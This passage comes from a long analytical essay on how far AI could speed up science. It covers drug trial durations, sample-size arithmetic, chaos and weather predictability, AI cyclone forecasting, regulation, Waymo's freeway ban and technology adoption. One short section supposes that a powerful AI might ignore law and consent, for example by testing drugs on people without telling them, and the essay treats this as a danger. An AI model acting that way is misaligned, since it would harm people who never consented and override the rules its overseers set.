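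| Phase III | 3.3 | Designing the trial, reading the results | Following patients long enough to see a benefit | Opening hospitals, finding patients |
| Review | 1.3 | Checking the evidence | None | Waiting for reviewers |

The durations for the trials and review come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and describe successful drugs between 2011 and 2020. They add up to the 10.5 years from phase I to approval, so they must include any gaps between trials. The first row is much less certain because it comes from *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, which covered only nine companies. It is the median time from a company's first financing to its first human trial. Aitken gives a median of 11 to 16 years from first patent or human trial to American launch, so the total of 15.6 years is near the top of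 that range.

If discovery and animal studies took no time, the total would fall from 15.6 years to 10.5, making the process only 1.5 times as fast. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, argues that AI has already moved the bottleneck from designing molecules to testing them. He contrasts drugs with software, where testing is also digital, so an AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without waiting for anything physical.

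Recent results fit his argument. At small drug companies, 75% of programs that used AI succeeded in phase I, substantially more than comparable programs without it (Roland, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, 2026). Phase II success rates were about the same, and AI had no visible effect on the industry's overall speed. By July 2026, no AI-discovered drug had won approval in the United States (Axios, *How AI is supercharging drug development*, 2026). But the lack of approvals is weak evidence about the drugs' quality, because a drug that entered phase I in 2020 and took the typical 10.5 years would win approval only around 2030.

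Most of a trial's time passes while patients are enrolling or under observation. *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), a slide deck from CTTI, a partnership between the American drug regulator (the FDA) and Duke University, gives figures for 2021 to 2024. Phase III trials spent 15% of their time on setup and 4% on closing the data, and the other 81% fell between the first patient's first visit and the last patient's last visit. This period covers both recruitment and follow-up, and adding sites could shorten only the recruitment.

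*Seamless phase IIa/IIb adaptive design with the same primary endpoint* separates them in a worked plan for two trials, a small one to test whether a drug works and a larger one to find the dose:

- Recruitment takes 12 months for the first trial and 15 for the second.
- Follow-up of the last patients takes 4.5 months in each trial.
- A gap for decisions between the trials takes 6 months.

The total is 42 months, of which only nine are spent waiting for biological effects. Merging the two trials into one reduces the total to 32 months. If recruitment and decisions took no time, the two trials would take nine months in sequence, or 4.5 months if they could run side by side. Follow-up is much longer for some diseases. Average study length ranged from 1.1 years for sensory-organ drugs to 3.9 years for cancer drugs, according to *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma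 companies*.

### Larger effects need fewer patients

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from chance. The standard sample-size formula supports him. Let d be the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes, which measures how much patients vary. The number of patients n in each of two groups follows in three steps:

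1. The difference between the two groups' averages has a random error of √(2/n), in the same units as d.
2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% threshold, d must be about 2.8 times this error.
3. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about **16 ÷ d²**.

The number of patients a trial needs therefore falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many. The next table is for a trial that recruits 50 patients a month and follows each for a year.

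| Effect d | Patients in both groups | Months of recruitment | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,200 | 64 | 76 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 16 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 | 32 | under 1 | about 13 |

Doubling the effect from 0.1 to 0.2 saves four years, but doubling it from 0.5 to 1 saves only about two months, because nearly all the remaining time is follow-up.

Finding a drug's rare harms takes just as many patients even if the drug works very well. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Recruiting them at 50 a month would take five years. Doctors may accept less evidence about rare harms for a drug that treats a deadly cancer, but probably not for one that healthy people would take for decades.

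Choosing the right patients can also increase the effect. If a drug helps only one patient in four, a trial restricted to those patients has four times the average benefit and needs a sixteenth as many participants. The researchers must screen four people to find each participant, so they screen a quarter as many people as they would otherwise have enrolled.

*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed for selected patients spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Review took about six months for both. The comparison was not randomized, so effect size may not explain the whole gap.

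### Queues and habits that look like biology

Today's average durations are a poor guide to the minimum, since they include a lot of waiting that has nothing to do with patients' bodies. The gaps between trials added 32 months to a typical drug's development in 2022 and 17 months in 2024, according to Roland's 2025 figures, and human biology can't explain that drop. In 2025 the gaps grew by three months, the IQVIA Institute reported. An IQVIA executive writing in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) blames the gaps on late decisions and poor preparation for the next trial. His company sells help with such problems, but the large changes over a few years support his explanation.

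Paperwork causes similar delays. *Comparison of two data collection processes in clinical studies* describes 27 studies in which about eight months passed between the last patient's last visit and the final version of the data. Replacing paper forms with electronic ones made little difference to this wait. The trials in CTTI's figures took about 60 working days for the same step. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in the most recent period covered by *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

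The fastest comparable case is a better guide to the minimum time, because the minimum can't be longer than a time somebody has already achieved. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that drugs for rare diseases spent a median of 7.2 years in clinical development, but one of them, adagrasib, took 2.9. For infectious diseases, *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median of 7.3 years and a minimum of eight months, for two COVID vaccines. The slowest drug, an antibiotic, took 18.6 years, partly because its makers had to change the manufacturing process several times.

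Some steps that now happen in sequence could overlap, though forecasters also tend to assume from current practice that they can't. Eight of the startups' drugs either skipped a separate phase I trial or combined it with phase II. A company could in principle also start phase III before phase II ends. Companies usually wait because only 31% of drugs that enter phase II go on to phase III, by CTTI's figures for 2014 to 2021. A company that never waited would pay for more than three phase III trials for every drug that passed phase II, and would give thousands of patients drugs that don't work. If better drug design raised the pass rate to 80%, the company would pay for only 1.25 trials for each drug that passed, and the years saved might well be worth the extra cost.

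## Testing whether data or predictability runs out

Finishing an experiment sooner is only useful if the result helps settle a question. Some fields lack the observations they need to settle their main questions. Others study systems that become unpredictable after a while, however good the observations are.

### How much evidence an observation carries

Researchers can tell two theories apart only with observations on which the theories disagree. Suppose one theory predicts that 50% of a certain kind of particle will decay in a particular way, and its rival predicts 57%. If the first theory is right, each decay multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.01 on average. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.01, so each observation carries 0.01 *nats* of evidence. Nats from independent observations add up, which makes the total easy to calculate. Starting from even odds, reaching odds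 of 1,000 to 1 takes

ln(1,000) ÷ 0.01 = 6.9 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 690 observations.

An experiment that carries 0.1 nats per observation needs about 69 observations. The theories would have to disagree more about its result, for example by predicting 50% and 71%. Evidence per observation grows roughly with the square of the disagreement, so tripling the disagreement gives about nine times the evidence. The same rule lets a trial of a stronger drug use fewer patients. These figures are averages. After 690 observations, luck typically moves the total up or down by about 3.7 nats, so a careful team would plan for more observations.

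No analysis can get more evidence out of data than the data contain. If two theories make the same prediction for every measurement anyone has taken, even a superintelligence can't use those measurements to choose between them.

Better analysis can still recover evidence that people waste. Suppose a laboratory looks for a small shift in a measurement that follows a bell curve, but records only whether each reading is above or below the old average. Using the full readings would cut the number it needs by about 36%, and no other analysis could save more. Choosing the better experiment in the particle example saves 90%, so intelligence may help more in choosing experiments than in analysing their results.

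Intelligence can also produce new theories, but these need evidence too. If 1,000 theories start out equally plausible and each rival is as hard to rule out as the one above, picking the right one with the same confidence takes about twice as many observations.

### Particle physics and the price of new data

Amodei gives particle physics as an example of a field short of data. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, fits most of what accelerators have measured. To go beyond it, physicists need to find either a new particle or a small deviation from its predictions. Because of the square rule, detecting a deviation one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many collisions.

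The first new data should come from an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, the main accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. The upgrade will let physicists look for new particles and study the Higgs boson more precisely, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). The next machine would be the Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometers around that would collide electrons with positrons. CERN's governing council agreed in May 2026 to move ahead with it, but CERN still has to find 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion).

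CERN could cover 65% of the construction cost from its existing budget, Scientific American reported, which leaves a gap of more than 5 billion francs. A final decision is due in 2028, according to CERN's *The public consultation process for the Future Circular Collider (FCC) project* (2026). CERN plans to spread construction spending over 12 years and start operations in the mid-2040s.

If the collider were approved in 2028 and would normally start in 2045, an AI that halved the time between those dates would bring the first data in 2036 or 2037. A ten-year forecast made today would therefore include almost none of that data. Amodei allows that a superintelligence might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator, which is much of what it could do here. It might also find a cheaper design. Scientific American reported that some physicists already think a smaller linear collider could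 meet the scientific goals of the first stage.

Amodei's example is convincing for theories that agree on everything physicists have measured so far. It is less convincing for particle physics as a whole, because the Large Hadron Collider produces far too many collisions to store and discards nearly all of them as they happen. A better rule for choosing which to keep could yield more evidence from the same machine.

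### Evidence that people leave unused

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes almost the opposite view in his May 2008 story "That Alien Message". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence better than other physicists but still very inefficiently in absolute terms. In the story, a huge team studies a transmission from space bit by bit, and could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

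*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, calls the claim about the apple wrong or at least misleading. A rough calculation supports this. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimeters by the third. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. A webcam can't detect such a small difference, so the apple's motion gives practically no evidence for one theory over the other. Three positions also can't show that the acceleration is constant, since some parabola always fits three points.

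Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, and it might. But it would also think of many other theories that fit the three frames equally well, and it would need more data to choose among them.

His broader point about wasted evidence is stronger. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, but physicists lacked the idea needed to explain it properly until Einstein's work in 1915.

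Weather forecasting is a more recent example. An older way to forecast from data alone was to find a past day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that, by one estimate, this needed about 10^30 years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. They learn a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn from one region to another. The 10^30-year requirement came mostly from the method, so anyone who estimates how much data a field needs should say which method they are assuming.

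### Chaos and forecast horizons

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess. The time this takes is

forecast horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error ÷ starting error).

Suppose errors double every two days, a forecaster knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and the forecast stops being useful when it is off by 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times before reaching that limit, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Measuring ten times as accurately allows about 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10), which adds about 6.6 days. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days.

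This is why Amodei counts chaos as a limit on intelligence. How much it matters depends on how quickly prediction errors double. The planets also form a chaotic system, but errors in predicting their positions take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Under the logarithmic rule, extending the horizon has diminishing returns but no cap. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a cap on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Errors in small patterns, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger patterns. Measuring ever finer detail therefore adds less and less time to the forecast.

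In a simple theory of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest pattern they can measure, they extend their forecasts by only 63% as much as the previous halving did. If the first halving adds five days, five halvings add a total of 12.2 days and ten add 13.4. Even with perfect instruments, the total can't exceed 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report on an early computer model whose errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the limit. More detailed simulations have since given limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

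### A day gained on hurricanes

AI has improved forecasts well inside these limits. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (*Nature*, August 2026) describes Google DeepMind's model WeatherNext Cyclones. Its developers trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. It predicted the storms' tracks, strength and size about a day further ahead than leading models could, so its three-day forecasts were about as good as those models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) compares this gain to a decade of ordinary progress.

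The model achieved this with data on a grid of 28-kilometer squares, far coarser than specialized hurricane models use. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required fine detail around its core. The coarse data apparently held more information about strength than they had realized, another example of unused evidence. Google DeepMind says it does not fully understand how the model does so well at this resolution.

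Results from the 2026 season agree with the test. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September the model had predicted storm tracks better than every other public model and better than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Atlantic evidence is limited because that ocean had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes. The success does not extend to AI models in general, which persistently underestimate how strong storms are, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026).

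None of this tests Lorenz's limit. If errors double every two days, cutting the starting error by about 30% extends the forecast by one day, which is possible whether or not the limit exists. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee noted that the first version of the *Nature* paper presented forecasts up to 15 days ahead but gave little evidence beyond five days. The referee also thought the model was unlikely to have reached the limit of predictability for these storms.

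### Can AI see past two weeks?

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit more directly with GraphCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind. They started a forecast from the recorded weather, compared it with what happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 cases with longer calculations, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

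This method requires data on the future weather, so nobody can use it to make a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim offered it as proof that suitable starting conditions exist, which would mean the atmosphere is predictable for longer than two weeks. But the changes to the starting conditions might also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

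In November 2026 they examined this doubt in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. This time they also tried adjusting GraphCast itself, with the starting conditions unchanged. Over ten days, this cut the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. A lower error after either adjustment therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong.

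Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both models. GraphCast's gain from those changes fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original gain was apparently specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit to the atmosphere's predictability, because some of it may be due to overfitting.

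AI weather models also seem to lack the process behind Lorenz's cap, which is the rapid early growth of tiny errors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four of these models from one date in June 2021. Errors spread to larger patterns, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. This evidence is limited because three of the models started with small-scale errors already at full size. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with errors small enough to show the growth, and they did not grow rapidly in its runs.

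Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a likely cause in the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained 12 copies of one AI design on a simplified artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying the amount of detail in each copy's training data. With full detail, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the equations, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version gave them for only 2.0 days and its errors grew faster. Some of that drop may instead come from the hourly version feeding its own output back into itself 24 times as often.

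An AI model that lacks rapid small-scale error growth can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim's best reply is that they compared GraphCast with real weather, which would be hard to follow for a month if small errors quickly ruined the forecast. That reply is much weaker if the match is partly due to overfitting. For now, a forecaster might assume that day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable after two to three weeks and treat a month as an optimistic case.

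### Predicting, steering and redesigning

People can sometimes control a system even when they can't predict its behavior far ahead. Suppose someone balances a broom upright on one hand, and any error in judging its tilt doubles every fifth of a second. An error of 0.1 degrees grows about a thousandfold in two seconds, so nobody can predict which way the broom will fall. But a person who looks and corrects every fifth of a second keeps the error near 0.2 degrees. Bolting the broom to a wall would keep it upright without any prediction or correction.

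The same applies to Amodei's example of the three-body problem. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point in space where the combined pull of the Sun and the Earth makes small errors grow, so its controllers keep it in place with a short rocket burn every few weeks. Steering a system this way requires measuring it often and being able to push it hard enough to correct the errors. Forecasters can't do that to a hurricane, but a city can build higher sea walls, which work even if no one knows when the next storm will come.

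Amodei makes a related point about biology, where he thinks a few discoveries did so much because they "cut through intrinsic complexity". His framework lists complexity as a limit without separating the two uses of knowledge, so a forecaster has to ask whether progress in the field requires prediction at all. The following test finds which shortage a field has:

1. Give the existing data to better analysts or better software. If the answers improve, as they did for hurricanes, the field was short of analysis, and more intelligence will help immediately.
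2. If they don't improve, calculate how much evidence the data carry between the leading theories. A figure near zero means the field is short of observations, and the estimate should include the price and opening date of the instrument that would supply them.
3. If the field makes forecasts, compare the gains from successive tenfold improvements in measurement. Equal gains mean the logarithmic rule holds, while shrinking gains suggest that a cap is near.
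4. If prediction is the limit, check whether frequent corrections or a different design would achieve the same goal. If so, estimate how soon someone could build the controls or the new design, and leave the forecast horizon out of the calculation.

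## Allowing for law, consent and adoption

Before a higher sea wall can protect a city, someone has to grant the permits, residents have to accept the wall, and the public works department has to learn how to maintain it. Amodei puts all such delays under "constraints from humans". They are easier to estimate as three separate limits:

- **Laws and approvals**, such as building permits and drug reviews, which a government can change.
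- **Consent and safety**, meaning people's right not to have others harm them or expose them to risks they haven't accepted.
- **Adoption**, the time people and organizations take to change how they work.

### A limit that is partly a choice

Amodei writes that many things can't be done without breaking laws, harming people or "messing up society", and that an aligned AI (one that shares human aims) wouldn't want to do them. He treats an AI that did them anyway as a danger, not a faster route to progress.

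Unlike the speed of light, law and consent are therefore limits that a powerful AI might be able to ignore. It might, for example, be able to test a drug on people without telling them, and Amodei's forecast assumes that it won't. A forecast of a cure within three years should state which rules the AI obeys, because the same AI could be faster under looser rules. Voters may loosen them, and Amodei thinks many existing rules are inefficient or harmful.

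Adoption depends less on permission. If a hospital takes a year to connect a new program to its old records system, nobody chose that delay, and an AI that rewrote the old system could shorten it.

### Nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators

Amodei blames regulation or misplaced fears for the limited impact of his three examples. AI might make an expensive technology cheaper, but it can't lift a ban, so how much it could help depends on how much cost limited that impact.

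Both regulation and economics held back nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators ordered changes to reactors that were already under construction, which added years and expense. But utilities had started canceling orders before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were originally estimated to cost about $14 billion but ended up costing about $35 billion, partly because of faulty prefabricated parts and the main contractor's bankruptcy. The limit was more clearly political in Germany, which closed its last three reactors in 2023 even though they still worked and their owners had paid for their construction long before.

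Cost probably limited supersonic flight more than law did. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. The ban didn't apply over the Atlantic, yet only Air France and British Airways bought Concorde. It burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Overland routes might have created a big enough market to pay for a more efficient successor, so the ban may still have held supersonic flight back.

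Elevators are the best of the three examples. In 2024 the housing researcher Stephen Smith reported that a basic four-stop elevator cost about $158,000 in New York and about $36,000 in Switzerland. Switzerland also has high wages and safety rules, so neither explains the gap. Smith blamed American requirements for larger cabins, technical standards that differ from those in most other countries, and union rules that limit factory assembly. These rules raise the price of elevators without banning them, so regulation and cost are sometimes not separate explanations.

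### Nine months for a vaccine

Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months and argues that about two months might have been enough. The nine months match the time from the first volunteer's injection to emergency authorization in the United States. The 2020 timeline for Moderna's vaccine breaks down as follows.

| Step | Dates | Days | What it protected against |
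|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | March 16 to July 27 | 133 | Harmful or ineffective doses |
| Large trial, up to the first result | July 27 to November 16 | 112 | A vaccine that doesn't work or makes the disease worse |
| Further follow-up and application | November 16 to 30 | 14 | Side effects in the weeks after the second dose |
| Regulator's review | November 30 to December 18 | 18 | Errors in the company's data or manufacturing |

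An instant review would have saved only 18 of the 277 days. Trials took up nearly all of the seven months between Amodei's two figures.

Moderna gave the two doses four weeks apart and counted infections only from two weeks after the second, so no infection could count until day 42. Even if the large trial had started on the first day, a two-month schedule would have left less than three weeks for enough people to catch the virus. Approval in two months would have required a different kind of evidence, such as antibody levels from the early trials or a trial that deliberately infected volunteers.

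Relying on antibody levels alone would have been risky. CureVac's mRNA vaccine also produced antibodies in early trials, but it was only 48% effective in a large trial in 2021. In the 1960s, a vaccine against another respiratory virus, RSV, made the disease worse in infants, and two of them died.

Waiting also did harm. More than 200,000 Americans died of COVID between mid-May and mid-December 2020, though approval in May would have saved only some of them because manufacturers had very few doses by then. The nine-month timeline also didn't reveal every harm from the vaccine. Doctors discovered the rare heart inflammation in young men only in 2021, after millions of injections. A two-month timeline was possible only if people had accepted more uncertainty about whether the vaccine worked, so most of the difference between two and nine months was due to consent and safety rather than paperwork.

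### Electric motors and the J-curve

Amodei considers the economics of *general purpose technologies* the closest to his question. Many industries can use these technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, and they keep improving. They need *intangible investments*, including training, new procedures and reorganization, before they yield benefits.

Factory electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factory power in 1899, well over a decade after the first power stations opened, and about half by 1920.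 *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banks, recounts the economist Paul David's 1990 comparison of electrification with computers.

The *productivity J-curve*, from a 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how measured productivity dips and then rises during this process, forming a J on a graph. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 1,000 parts a week. The company buys an AI system and has ten employees spend a year redesigning the work around it. Output falls to 900 parts, so measured productivity drops by 10%, because accountants record the redesign as an expense rather than an investment. If the new system then raises output to 1,200, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point.

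*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors corrected for these investments and found that productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. It also puts the lag for major technologies at up to 20 or 30 years.

The J-curve combines a measurement error with a real delay. The error omits output the economy has already produced, but at 15.9% it is far too small to hide a tenfold speed-up. Only the delay, the year of redesign, belongs in a forecast.

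That delay may be much shorter for AI than it was for electricity, since few companies need a new building to use software. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* assumes costs come in the first 12 to 18 months and benefits over 24 to 42 months. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Census Bureau data from 2025 also show early disruption and later improvement at most firms that adopted industrial AI. Reorganization still seems to matter a great deal. *The Innovation Tax* cites a finding from 2000 that firms gained three to five times as much from information technology if they also let more employees make decisions, although better-run firms may have been more likely to do both.

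### Waymo and the freeway

A current dispute in California involves law, safety and a technical fault. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

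Waymo defends itself by citing its overall record. It calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, or 82% fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

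In June, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It issued two more in November, both covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The other concerned police directing traffic by hand and followed a collision. Federal investigators are also examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after the company said it had fixed the problem.

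Both sides can be right, because a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still endanger a road crew that never agreed to the risk. The crash figures are averages over many kinds of driving, and closed freeway lanes can account for only a tiny part of it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but so few cases are weak evidence about a rare and deadly kind of crash. The ban may also cause some injuries if passengers switch to human drivers.

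An AI driver that reliably recognized closed lanes would probably have avoided the ban. If forecasters attribute the whole delay to regulation, they will wrongly conclude that better AI couldn't have shortened it.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University believe barriers outside the technology will set the pace for AI in general. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Developers build a model, they turn it into products, individuals learn to use those products, and organizations and laws change. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of those limits.

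Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but in 2025, almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. This example partly weakens their argument, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A single change to the product removed much of the barrier.

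Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Because the hospital adopted AI eagerly, this is better evidence that AI and radiologists are complements than that adoption is slow.

Supporters of rapid adoption reply that advanced AI could overcome its own deployment bottlenecks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this argument alongside the case for slow adoption. An AI could train staff, rewrite old software and prepare a safety application, but it couldn't approve the application. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

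Another reply is that fast adopters can bypass slow ones. Suppose firms with 10% of an industry's sales double their productivity with AI. If every firm keeps its share of the industry's workers and equipment, total output rises by only 10%. If the fast firms expand until they have half of the workers and equipment, it rises by 50%. How quickly they can expand depends on how easily customers and workers can switch firms. Customers can change software suppliers in weeks, but patients can rarely change hospital systems that quickly.

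*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American economic research group EIG, cites evidence that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to others, and that the gap between them has been growing. Fast adopters may therefore do very well without the rest of the economy catching up.

Amodei also suggests that AI could help create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for clinical trials. One permissive country could produce evidence that benefits everyone, but patients elsewhere would still need their own regulators to accept it. Restrictions in one place can also lead to caution elsewhere. California's order applied only within the state, yet Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

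### Putting a range on the delay

A forecaster can turn a delay into a number by estimating m, the number of years until half of the eventual users have the technology. If adoption is slow at first, fastest around m and nearly complete within T years, then

average share of users over the period = 1 − m/T.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. If "widespread" means half of the eventual users, the formula gives these results for a ten-year forecast.

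| Technology | Years until half have it | Average share over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | 1 to 4 | 60% to 90% |
| Medical diagnosis | 3 to 5 | 50% to 70% |
| Factory electrification | almost 40 | close to zero |

The formula doesn't apply to electrification, which took far longer than ten years, but the last row is a useful warning for any technology that requires new buildings or a complete reorganization.

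To use the formula for a particular field:

1. Decide whether the forecast is about discovery or use. A mathematical proof needs no regulator, while a cure that reaches most patients needs many.
2. Leave out any delay the estimate already includes, such as the months a drug spends in trials and review.
3. Take the low end of m from the fastest comparable case and the high end from a typical one. If the technology requires reorganization, choose cases that required it too.
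4. Treat a possible ban as a separate scenario with its own probability, because a ban may have no end date.

Suppose a diagnostic AI would prevent 40% of errors wherever doctors use it. If m is between three and five years, it prevents 20% to 28% of all errors over the decade. If there is also a one-in-four chance that regulators refuse to approve it for the whole period, the forecast should assign a 75% probability to that range and a 25% probability to no reduction, rather than average them to 15% to 21%, which describes neither outcome.

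## Judging which limits weaken over time: the case of biology

Slow trials and shortages of test animals may be much less of a problem by the end of a ten-year forecast, especially if AI works on them throughout. Amodei's most detailed account of how limits weaken is about biology, and it includes a number that others can check.

### Short run and long run

Amodei's example of cell studies replacing animal experiments shows how new methods can raise σ.

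Suppose a laboratory can run 12 mouse studies a year and has three ways to get a result.

| Method | Analysis per result | Mouse studies per result | Most results a year | Total analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice only | 1 week | 1 | 12 | 12 weeks |
| Screening in cells first | 3 weeks | 1/3 | 36 | 108 weeks |
| Detailed cell models | 9 weeks | 1/9 | 108 | 972 weeks |

With any one of these methods, σ is 0, because extra analysis adds nothing once the mouse studies run out. But a laboratory that can change methods gets three times as many results from nine times as much analysis, which matches the square-root rule for σ = 1. If nobody invents a fourth method, output stops rising at 108.

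*Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015) describes a whole economy this way. The range of available techniques determines the long-run σ between capital and labor, while the cost of changing techniques keeps the two complementary in the short run. The long-run σ need not be 1, and it would be lower if each new method required more analysis to save the same number of mice.

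Jones and Tonetti keep σ between tasks fixed and treat a new method as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, drug developers will always have to check whether a drug is poisonous, and testing it on mice is one procedure for doing so. A forecaster who expects a better procedure can therefore leave σ at 1/2 and raise the productivity of that task. Raising σ as well would count the same improvement twice.

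### Rebuilding the tenfold estimate

Amodei's estimate for biology has four steps:

1. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. These discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field.
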